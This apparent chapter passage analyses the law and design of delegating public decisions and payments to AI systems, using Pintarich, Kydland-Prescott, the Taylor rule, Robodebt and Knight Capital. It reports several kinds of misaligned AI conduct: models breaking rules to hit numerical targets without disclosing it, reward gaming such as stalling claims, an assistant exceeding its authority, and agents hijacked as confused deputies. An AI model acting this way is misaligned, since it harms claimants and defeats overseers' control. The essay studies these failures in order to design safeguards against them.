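Britain, where the SCHUFA ruling isn't binding, loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make significant automated decisions on most of the grounds that data-protection law recognises, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no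 "meaningful human involvement", which should cover a decision that an official approved without reading. Britain therefore now protects people mainly by giving them remedies after a decision, rather than by limiting when an organisation may automate.

### What legislatures learned from delegating to experts

In the United States, the constitutional argument is mostly about how much power Congress may give to an agency. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). On questions of major importance, it must also delegate explicitly. The intelligible principle test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecoms subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, partly because the company remained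 subordinate to the agency, which made the decisions.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that administrative law is a guide to delegating to AI. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may come to pursue aims of their own. To benefit from that expertise while limiting the risk, legislatures delegate for limited purposes and keep some matters for themselves. Courts then require the agency to consider the evidence, give its true reasons, and hear from the people affected. A judge who can't tell whether an agency set the right safety limit for a chemical can still tell whether it ignored half the studies. Caputo suggests that people could supervise an AI system in the same way when they can't fully judge its answers.

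Caputo discusses decisions about how to govern AI itself. In one example, an AI system researches and proposes the level of risk at which an AI company must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. Caputo suggests that decisions about such risk thresholds and about the military use of autonomous AI may need human design, or at least substantial human instruction and oversight. Caputo calls the paper preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems.

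The comparison with agencies fits poorly in part because an agency is a legal body with duties of its own, and an AI system is not. When an American court finds an agency's reasoning inadequate, it can send the decision back, and the agency's officials have to reconsider it. Sending a case back to a model only runs the model again. It may repeat the mistake or, as the tests of repeated decisions showed, give a different answer for no reason.

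An intelligible principle also gives a model less guidance than it gives an agency. Congress can tell an agency to act "in the public interest" because the agency's lawyers know how courts and earlier officials have understood those words. A model was trained on much of the same material, but its deployer can't assume it will apply the words the same way, and has to test it on real cases. An update may change how the model applies them without anyone amending the principle.

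Process is also a weaker safeguard if the system can effortlessly produce a convincing record, whereas an agency that invents its reasons after the fact needs many people to keep quiet about it. Caputo replies that researchers can study a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which might eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's motives. That may happen, but an agency can't rely on it yet, because models in the purchasing experiment sometimes broke the rule with no mention of it.

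The analogy between an AI system and an agency is more useful for deciding what to delegate than for controlling the system afterwards. Limiting the purposes of a power, reserving some matters and naming an accountable holder work much the same way for a learned system as for an agency. But judicial review depends on a body that can understand a court's criticism and change its behaviour.

### Outputs that nobody intended

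Even if a statute clearly allows an agency to use a system, it is unclear whether the agency has thereby authorised everything the system might produce. The closest case involved only a letter template.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in late-payment interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a bulk-letter template and sent the letter without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

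In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office won by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. It found that the official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision to waive it. The majority accepted that the letter naturally read as saying the payment would settle everything, and that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. It also refused to let Pintarich argue at that late stage that the letter was a contract or that the tax office could not go back on its word. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

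Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. Kerr would have asked whether the act was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Kerr reasoned that since the official had authority over the request and had meant to send a letter about it, the agency could not disown the letter merely because its contents differed from what the official had in mind. Kerr saw no difference between this mistake and signing a badly typed letter without checking it.

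Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a fully automated system never makes a decision, because no official reaches a conclusion in any of its cases. A claimant might then be unable to challenge a refusal or rely on an award. The case did not involve such a system, and the majority accepted that their definition might not suit every issue. A legislature can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats the system's output as a decision. Kerr cites section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own.

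But such legislation makes it more important to know which outputs it covers. If it covered all of them, a claimant who obtained a £50,000 award by hiding an instruction to the system in a letter would be lawfully entitled to the money. The system would in effect have widened its own mandate, which the Albanian court said technology cannot do. If the agency could instead disown any output it had not intended, recipients could not safely spend their awards.

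Courts should separate whether an output is a decision from whether it is a lawful one, as they already do with officials. An output that looks like an ordinary award should take effect, even if nobody intended it, until the agency corrects it by a proper procedure with notice to the claimant. If it falls outside the mandate, the agency may correct it but still has to answer for the harm. An output that no reasonable person would take for a valid decision, such as Kerr's example of a tax demand from a dog catcher, should have no effect at all. This puts most of the cost of a malfunction on the agency, which chose the system and can test it. The objection that public money then pays for errors Parliament never approved has some force where the sums are large or the claimant knew of the mistake.

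Discretion is harder to delegate because a system can reach a lawful outcome for an improper reason. For example, the law may allow a late claim to be refused, but the system may have refused it because of the claimant's spelling. A court would overturn an official's decision made on that ground. The mandate therefore has to specify what the system may take into account as well as what it may decide.

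### The benefits agency's checklist

Suppose the invented agency is in a country with rules like those of the EU or Britain, and its founding Act allows it to decide claims "through its staff".

1. Who holds the power? Parliament gave the power to decide claims to the agency. The company that provides the system has no share in it, whatever the contract says.
2. May the agency pass it on? It may pass the power to staff, but the Act doesn't mention automated systems. Until Parliament changes the Act, the system can only inform or recommend. Some 500 officials would have to make the decisions themselves.
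3. What legal basis does it need? Parliament should amend the Act so that the system's awards and refusals count as the agency's decisions, with a right to human intervention and to contest the result. The amendment also has to cover health data, which is easy to overlook. A claimant who explains a late claim by a stay in hospital is giving the system medical information, and both the EU and Britain restrict automated decisions that use it.
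4. Which decisions does it reserve? Refusing a late claim should be one, since it takes judgement and a mistake can cost someone the rent. The system may still accept a late claim by itself. This will let through some weak excuses, a cost that Parliament should accept openly. Accusing a claimant of fraud and changing the system's mandate should also stay with named officials.
5. What has it authorised the payment agent to do? Only the payments in its mandate. Access to the whole account gives the agent no legal authority over the rest of the money, so any other payment is unauthorised from the start.
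6. Who stays responsible? The agency does, and its chief executive answers to Parliament. The most that the contract can do is make the provider reimburse the agency for faults.
7. What happens to mistaken awards? The agency pays them until it has given notice of a correction. It does not reclaim money that a claimant spent in good faith, unless the claimant caused the mistake or should have noticed it.

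## Writing the rules the system must apply

Once Parliament has amended its Act, the benefits agency may let the system decide claims, but somebody still has to write the conditions the system will apply. Each condition can be a rule, such as household income below £1,500 a month, or a standard, such as a good reason for claiming late. Rules take more work to write because the drafters have to think through the cases in advance, but they save decision-makers from having to do that thinking again in each case, as they must with standards. Rules therefore usually make sense for decisions that officials make in great numbers, and standards for decisions that are rare or varied.

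Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. Suppose a rule accepts a late claim only if the claimant spent at least three nights in hospital. It would reject someone who spent two nights in intensive care but accept someone who spent three nights in hospital and could easily have filed on time from a laptop. A standard could get both cases right, but neither claimant would know the decision beforehand, and two officials might disagree about it.

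A learned system can apply a standard to 10,000 claims a day almost as easily as a rule, so one of the main arguments for rules, that they are easier to apply, largely disappears. Decisions under a standard are still hard to predict, especially in borderline cases. Where the model is consistent, it is in effect applying a rule that nobody wrote, so claimants cannot read it.

Automation also forces an agency to decide things it could previously leave vague. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, points out that when an AI system advises on policy, somebody has to state the objective, because the system will pursue it. Barcelona is building a digital copy of the city to test planning decisions. By some accounts, a simulation of its scheme to limit traffic in blocks of streets showed almost no improvement in air pollution, although cleaner air was one of the scheme's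 aims. Anyone who still favoured the scheme would have to say what else it was for. The benefits agency must likewise say what its deadline is for. If the deadline exists to keep records fresh, a late claim with recent payslips does little harm, but if it exists to control spending, the payslips are irrelevant.

The agency can also combine the two forms by publishing a list of reasons that always excuse a late claim, such as a hospital stay or a death in the family, and sending every other late claim to an official. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 daily claims are late and 300 of those give a listed reason. The system accepts the 300, and the other 100 need five officials if each handles 20 claims a day. If officials keep accepting the same unlisted reason, the agency can add it to the list.

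### The case for deciding in advance

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe a policymaker who understands the economy, shares society's aims and chooses the best action every time, yet still does worse than one who follows a well-chosen rule. Their case for binding a decision-maker therefore does not depend on the usual reasons, which are suspected ignorance or bad motives. The two economists received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, partly for this argument.

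One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government had banned the houses, or been able to commit itself to building no dams, there would have been no houses to protect. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but an inventor who expected that might not have invented it.

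In the two-period version of the argument, S measures how well things turn out for society. People do x₁ today and x₂ tomorrow, and π₂ is tomorrow's policy. A policymaker who waits until tomorrow takes x₁ as fixed and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A policymaker who could commit today would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets is how much the expected policy changes what people do today, such as how many houses they build in the flood plain. The part in brackets is how much that change matters. Choosing the best action each time gives the best result only if one of these parts is zero.

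Kydland and Prescott applied their argument mainly to inflation. In their model, unemployment is u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once people have formed their expectations, a little extra inflation looks worthwhile to policymakers. But people know this and expect it, so the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment.

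This argument applies to a learned system to the extent that people can anticipate its decisions. People certainly try to, and the argument holds even if they only partly succeed. Suppose the agency tells its system to do the best it can for each late claimant. By then the deadline has passed and a refusal would help nobody, so the system pays. Each decision is defensible, but as word spreads, fewer people claim on time, and the agency has to work from older and less reliable records.

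The premise that the decision-maker chooses afresh each time fits an agent that plans towards a target much better than a system confined to narrow rules. The premise that the policymaker knows and shares society's aims is the weakest, since models in the tests described earlier often broke a rule to reach a numerical target. But this weakness strengthens the case for rules, because it revives the older argument, which Kydland and Prescott attribute to Milton Friedman, that policymakers know too little to be trusted with discretion.

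Central bankers struggle to commit their successors to a rule, because those successors will face temptations of their own. A model that nobody updates will not stop applying a rule because an election is coming, but the agency's managers might abandon it. They can replace the model or edit its instructions in an afternoon, so the commitment has to bind them as well as the software.

### A worked example: the Taylor rule

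Meyer (2002), in *Rules and Discretion*, described a strict rule for monetary policy as one where policymakers commit in advance to how they will respond to new data, after which their judgement no longer affects the outcome. The best-known candidate comes from Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*. It sets the central bank's short-term interest rate as follows:

policy rate = inflation + neutral real rate + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

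The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 4%, a target of 2%, a neutral real rate of 2% and an output gap of −1%, the policy rate is 4 + 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.5%.

Anyone who has these figures can check the result, so if the central bank chose 5% instead of 6.5%, everyone could see that it had departed from the rule and ask why. If inflation rose to 5%, the rule would give 8%, and a firm considering a loan could allow for the increase before the bank met. The rate rises by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, which makes borrowing more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

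There is some evidence that this sort of predictability helps. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compared actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates a rule would have prescribed, using the data that policymakers had at the time. Economies were more stable when policy was more rule-like, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing of policy changes suggests that the policy caused some of the stability, although a calm economy also makes a rule easier to follow.

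Central banks don't follow the Taylor rule mechanically, and Taylor didn't want them to. The rule has no term that measures financial panic. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the US Federal Reserve supplied extra money to the banks and cut rates well below what the rule implies, which helped restore confidence.

Taylor's other main case is the oil shock of 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in mid-October. US officials estimated that a one-year rise of 50% in oil prices would raise overall prices by about 1% and later reduce output by about the same amount. Applied literally, the rule would have raised interest rates by 1.5 points in response to the inflation, then lowered them by half a point as output fell. But the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, which showed that traders expected the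 shock to pass, and Taylor thought raising rates would have been a mistake.

Sometimes the numbers in a rule go out of date. The Federal Reserve's *Challenges Associated with Using Rules to Make Monetary Policy* (2018) reports that its policymakers' median estimate of the neutral real rate fell from 2.25% in January 2012 to 0.75% in September 2017. In the example above, that change alone would lower the prescribed rate by 1.5 percentage points. In 2009 most rules prescribed a rate below zero, which the Fed could not set, so it bought long-term securities instead.

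Policymakers also have to choose which rule to follow. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* (2018) lists five. One gives the output gap twice the weight and would produce a rate of 6% in the example. Another moves the rate only 15% of the way towards that figure each quarter, so a rate of 4% would rise to 4.3% after one quarter. Each rule can be defended as sensible, so policymakers still exercise a lot of discretion in choosing among them.

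Clive Crook, a Bloomberg columnist, argued in 2026 that the Fed had kept its rate at zero for too long after mid-2021, when versions of the Taylor rule already indicated an increase. He would treat a rule as a default that policymakers may override if they explain why. This works only if the public knows what the default is. Mint's *Kevin Warsh wants the US Fed to speak less* (2026), an opinion column, criticises the Fed's new chair for obscuring how the bank would respond to economic news.

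Taylor wrote that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". The claim about computers is out of date, since a learned system could read the oil futures and draw the same conclusion Taylor did. But if the system also decided when to set the formula aside, outsiders could no longer work out the interest rate, and the rule would become a standard. For the benefits agency, it is better to have the system apply the rule and have a named official approve and publish any exception.

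### Why no set of rules is complete

Economists and lawyers have long faced this problem in contracts. An agreement to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 next Tuesday does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that anyone who specifies what an AI system should do faces the same difficulty.

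Drafters leave gaps in rules for several reasons. They don't foresee every situation, and some they do foresee aren't worth the effort of writing down. Some conditions are useless because nobody could verify them, such as whether a benefit claimant honestly forgot the deadline. Drafters may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later or expect a court to fill it. Each reason has a counterpart in the design of AI systems. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models, and adds that human values are hard to turn into a precise objective even for situations the designers foresaw.

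A system can meet its written objective while defeating the purpose behind it. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Suppose a rule at the benefits agency requires a decision on every complete claim within ten days. A system could meet that limit every time by asking for an unnecessary document on the ninth day, which would make the claim incomplete and stop the clock. Claimants would then wait for months.

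A person doing the same job would usually see what the rule was for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover would walk around the vase, even if the mover's contract didn't mention vases either. Law and custom add implied terms to that contract, and a mover who ignores them may have to pay for the vase or lose the job. A written rule about vases wouldn't settle the matter, because if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, most people would accept a broken vase.

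The contrast between the mover and the robot has narrowed since 2018. A current language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people value, and could explain why it should spare the vase. But the stress tests described earlier showed that this knowledge doesn't guarantee good behaviour. And unlike the mover, a model has no money or job to lose.

More measurement can make the problem worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic work on teachers, which found that a school may do better to pay a fixed salary than to pay for test scores, because paying for scores encourages teachers to drill for tests and neglect what tests don't capture. The agency can easily count claims decided per day, but it is much harder to measure whether the system read a confused letter carefully, so the agency may do better to set no daily target.

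The agency should therefore write a purpose beside each rule and say what happens when no rule fits a case. Letting the system follow the purpose over the wording would be risky, because it would then have discretion over every rule. It is safer for the system to make no decision and pass the claim to an official when the wording and the purpose seem to conflict, or when no rule fits. The system will sometimes miss a conflict, so the agency also needs a measure that exposes evasion of a rule's purpose. For the ten-day limit, the agency could measure the total time from a claimant's first letter to the money arriving.

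### Robodebt

A rule can be complete and still be the wrong rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefit law required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight, but where the scheme lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the year's income evenly and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

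In this simplified case, somebody earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job, has no income and claims benefit for the other 13. The first A$100 of income in a fortnight is exempt, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
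| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | A$450 |

The reduction is (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$5,850 for a person who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

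The Royal Commission into the scheme found in its 2023 report that more than 450,000 people had wrong or inflated debts, according to Sheehy and Ng's *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*. Some lost their housing or went without food, some became severely mentally ill, and some killed themselves. Many of those affected did not know that software had calculated their debt, and assumed that a person had checked it.

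Robodebt was automation that followed fixed rules and did not learn them from data. Sheehy and Ng call it AI under a broad definition that includes simple yes-or-no logic. People wrote the averaging rule and the software applied it exactly, so more accurate software would have produced the same false debts.

The failure was in the translation from law to software. Nouws and Dobbe observe that designers can mistranslate a rule because the law is vague or because they want to simplify a complicated situation. A lawyer who worked through the case above by hand would have found the error in a few minutes. Every rule should therefore come with worked examples that the agency's lawyers have approved, including awkward ones such as seasonal workers, and the system should reproduce the answers. This is even more important for a learned system, because if past officials had often averaged incomes,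 a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, and nobody could detect this by reading the code.

### Changing the rules without losing them

The agency will have to correct its rules, but if it corrects them constantly, nobody can rely on them. Central banks face the same problem. The Federal Reserve warns that failing to update a rule when the economy changes leads to mistakes, while frequent amendments can damage a central bank's credibility. Taylor suggests that a rule should last at least several years, and that changes should usually be gradual and public because people have made plans and signed contracts under the old rule. Kydland and Prescott wanted rule changes to be slow and difficult except in an emergency, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years.

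Two years is too long for a benefits agency that has found an error like Robodebt's, but the principle can be adapted. The agency publishes its rules, with their purposes and worked examples, and any standing instructions that affect how the system decides claims. The developer may publish a document on how its models should behave, but the agency cannot amend that document and should not rely on it as a rule book. Publishing the rules helps some people game them, so the agency can reasonably withhold the signals it uses to select claims for fraud checks, provided an outside auditor sees them. It should still publish the conditions for getting the allowance.

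Each edition of the rules has a number and a starting date, and the record of each decision shows which edition and which version of the model produced it, so a claimant refused under edition 3.1 can find its exact text a year later. Amendments take effect on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. Before each date, the agency publishes the proposed wording with its reasons, estimates how many claims would be decided differently, and gives claimants' groups and staff time to object. A named official then approves or rejects the change and answers the main objections, but changes to entitlement go to Parliament. American agencies are starting to use AI in rulemaking, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that this will make decisions harder to explain and defend, so the official should be able to justify an amendment without relying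 on the system for the reasons.

In an emergency, the agency should be able to suspend a faulty rule within hours and send the affected claims to officials. Any temporary replacement should lapse after, say, 60 days unless it has gone through the ordinary procedure. Otherwise the agency could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to avoid consultation.

A new version of the model can change the rules in practice even if nobody edits their text. Kolt expects that legal doctrine may become both more brittle and more malleable as AI agents take over legal work. An update that changes how the model interprets "good reason" is a small example of the danger of malleability. The agency can check for such changes by keeping a representative set of past claims and running them through both the old and new versions.

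Models sometimes give a different answer when rerun on the same claim, so the agency first has to measure how often the old version does this. Suppose the old version changes its answer on 60 of 2,000 stored claims when rerun, while the new version differs from the old one on 100. If the new version made no difference, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 12, so a gap of 40 is very unlikely to be chance. The extra 2% would amount to 200 claims a day. Even if the new answers are better, the update would change the agency's rule, so the agency should use the amendment procedure before installing it. If the gap is small, the agency should still look at which claims changed, since a few dozen new refusals could all fall on people with the same disability.

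### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements that a system of rules must meet, at least to a fair degree, to count as law. Fuller had human officials in mind, but his list is also a good test of rules written for an automated system.

| Rules must be | How the benefits agency could fail |
|---|---|
| General | The system decides each late claim with no rule behind it |
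| Public | A standing instruction tells the system to doubt handwritten letters, and claimants never see it |
| Prospective | A new edition cuts awards for months that have already passed |
| Clear | The rules say "good reason" and give no examples |
| Free of contradiction | One rule requires original payslips and another requires claimants to apply online |
| Possible to obey | A claimant must produce records from an employer that has closed |
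| Stable | The provider updates the model every month and late claims come out differently each time |
| Applied as written | The published rule uses actual income and the software uses an average |

Robodebt failed the last requirement because the government's practice differed from the law it was supposed to apply. It also did badly on publicity, because people who didn't know how the government had calculated their debts could hardly contest the method.

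A learned system makes the last two requirements harder to meet. If a statute's wording stays the same for ten years, people will have a fair idea of what it means. But a model's decisions can drift while the wording of its rules stays the same, so the agency has to compare decisions as well as texts. The agency also can't tell from reading the rules whether the system applies them as written.

Fuller believed that governments that respected these requirements would find it harder to do evil. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the requirements are compatible with very great injustice, and he was right at least about individual rules. A published, clear and stable rule that denied the allowance to anyone with a criminal record could meet all eight requirements, and an automated system would apply it with no sympathetic official to soften it.

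## Setting limits the system cannot change

The payment agent receives the benefits agency's rules as text, and other text its language model has read can outweigh them, however well they are written. An instruction never to pay more than the award makes an overpayment less likely but not impossible. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives.

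An external limit is a restriction in separate software, such as the bank's payment system, that applies no matter what the agent decides. If that software rejects every payment above $5,000, an agent that somebody has tricked into trying to send $50,000 gets an error message. The agency still needs to give the agent instructions, because limits are too crude to express most of a mandate.

### Access without authority

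Because the payment agent's key works for the agency's whole account, the bank cannot tell an unauthorised payment from an authorised one. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access from its actual authority, and to back written instructions with permissions, approval gates and logs.

A small case from August 2026 shows what can happen without such limits. An AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it. The assistant evidently had enough access to remove the other customer, though it had no authority to do so.

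Excess access also helps attackers. The joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it misuses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's own identity.

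### The main limits

Narrow permissions limit the agent to what its task requires. The payment agent has to create payments but has no reason to change a claimant's bank details or read medical records. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices but cannot release funds without escalation. Software should check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up and never rechecked. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions or edit its logs.

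A cap per payment stops a single large transfer, but an agent can get around it by splitting the transfer into smaller ones. A total cap prevents this by limiting the sum of the agent's payments over a period, such as the past hour. A rate limit restricts the number of payments instead of the amount, for example by holding back any payment after the twentieth in a minute. All copies of the agent have to share the same counters, because ten copies with separate hourly caps of $250,000 could together pay out $2.5 million in an hour.

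A list of approved recipients restricts the agent to paying bank accounts that the agency has already verified. Another system or an official has to control the list, because otherwise the agent could add a recipient and then pay it. The list does not stop payments to a fraudster who has registered as a claimant.

Some acts are large or irreversible enough to need a second authorisation. The joint guidance suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes acts and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The approving agents should not be copies of the same model.

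Delayed settlement puts time between the agent's order and the moment the money leaves. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who approved it. An official's signature doesn't make a mistaken payment easier to recover, but a delay gives the agency a chance to cancel it before it goes out. If the agency holds payments for two hours and notices a fault within 30 minutes, it can cancel every bad payment still in the queue. But some claimants need the money for food that day, so the agency might release small payments at once and hold only the large ones.

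### How much the payment agent could lose

Suppose the agency caps each payment at $5,000, limits the agent to 20 payments a minute, and needs 30 minutes to detect a fault and halt it. (The amounts are in dollars for comparison with an American case below.) The most the agent could lose is

$5,000 × 20 × 30 = $3,000,000

The calculation assumes that every payment is the largest possible and goes to the wrong person, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail, or why. Halving any of the three numbers halves the loss, but some are much harder to halve than others.

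| Change | Largest possible loss | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3,000,000 | None |
| Halt within 15 minutes | $1,500,000 | Better alarms, and staff on duty day and night |
| Allow 10 payments a minute | $1,500,000 | Longer queues after an outage |
| Cap each payment at $1,500 | $900,000 | Officials handle the few larger back-payments |
| Add a rolling hourly cap of $250,000 | $250,000 | One more counter, and some waiting at busy times |

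Of the three original numbers, the cap per payment is the easiest to improve, because a monthly living allowance should rarely come near $5,000. The hourly cap is better still, because it cuts the largest loss by 92% without requiring the agency to hire anyone. At full speed, a faulty agent would reach the hourly cap after 50 payments, or two and a half minutes, so the loss would be the same whether staff need 15 minutes or 30.

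A rolling cap allows new payments as old ones drop out of the count, so a fault that nobody notices for eight hours overnight could cost $2 million. The agency should therefore make the agent stop when it reaches the cap and stay off until an official restarts it.

The cap must also be high enough to allow legitimate payments. Suppose the agent makes 6,000 payments a day averaging $600, spread evenly over 24 hours. That comes to $150,000 an hour, well below the $250,000 cap.

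### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The software was conventional, so the failure did not involve a model's judgement.

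A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new code started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally stopped sending orders once the customer's request was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that the function relied on, and nobody retested the function. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders for them. It sent millions, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

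None of Knight's limits could stop the unwanted orders. The account where the shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

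Knight instead relied on people to notice problems. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such emails. The main monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, and the technology team tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made them start sending bad orders too.

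The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to keep orders out of the market if they would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, or if they look like mistakes because they are duplicates or their price or size is out of range. A monitor that adds up trades afterwards doesn't satisfy the rule. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the regulator brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule is binding, unlike the practices for AI proposed in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence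 (AI)* (2026).

The position of a check matters as much as what it checks. Knight had controls at earlier stages, but not enough at the last point before orders left the firm, where it could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The benefits agency should likewise put its caps in the last software to run before the bank releases the money, and compare the number of payments with the number of awards there.

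### Signed payment mandates

A stricter version of that comparison requires a separate proof of authority for every payment. In September 2025, Google announced one such design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. A customer might ask an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale and spend no more than $1,000. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows.

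1. The agent turns the request into a list of constraints, such as the items, the permitted sellers and the budget.
2. The customer reads the list on a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, and signs it electronically. This creates an "open" mandate. It names the agent's own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.
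3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs the exact basket and price. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase.
4. The seller and the company that supplies the payment credentials compare the closed mandate with the open one. They must do so in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, and reject a purchase that breaks a constraint.

If the seller can't tell whether the purchase meets the conditions, it can send the decision back to the customer, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Afterwards, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what the customer allowed and what each party saw.

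The design has weak points. The agent writes the constraints, so if it misunderstands the request and the customer signs without reading, the mandate will authorise the wrong purchase. The specification also requires the agent not to use a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, but this becomes an external limit only if someone else tracks the agent's use of mandates.

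AP2 is a published specification with sample code. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body, began work in April on standards that draw on AP2 and a Mastercard scheme. AP2 leaves open how the parties should settle a dispute. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in June that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations, with people making the payments. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) listed liability for mistaken payments and consent to multiple transactions among the biggest unresolved issues.

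The benefits agency can use the same idea without waiting for a standard. Its claims system signs a record of each award that includes the claimant, the amount and a serial number, and the bank pays only signed awards, each only once. The payment agent never holds the signing key, so it could pay late or fail to pay, but it couldn't invent a payment. The caps would still be necessary in case the claims system signed thousands of bad awards.

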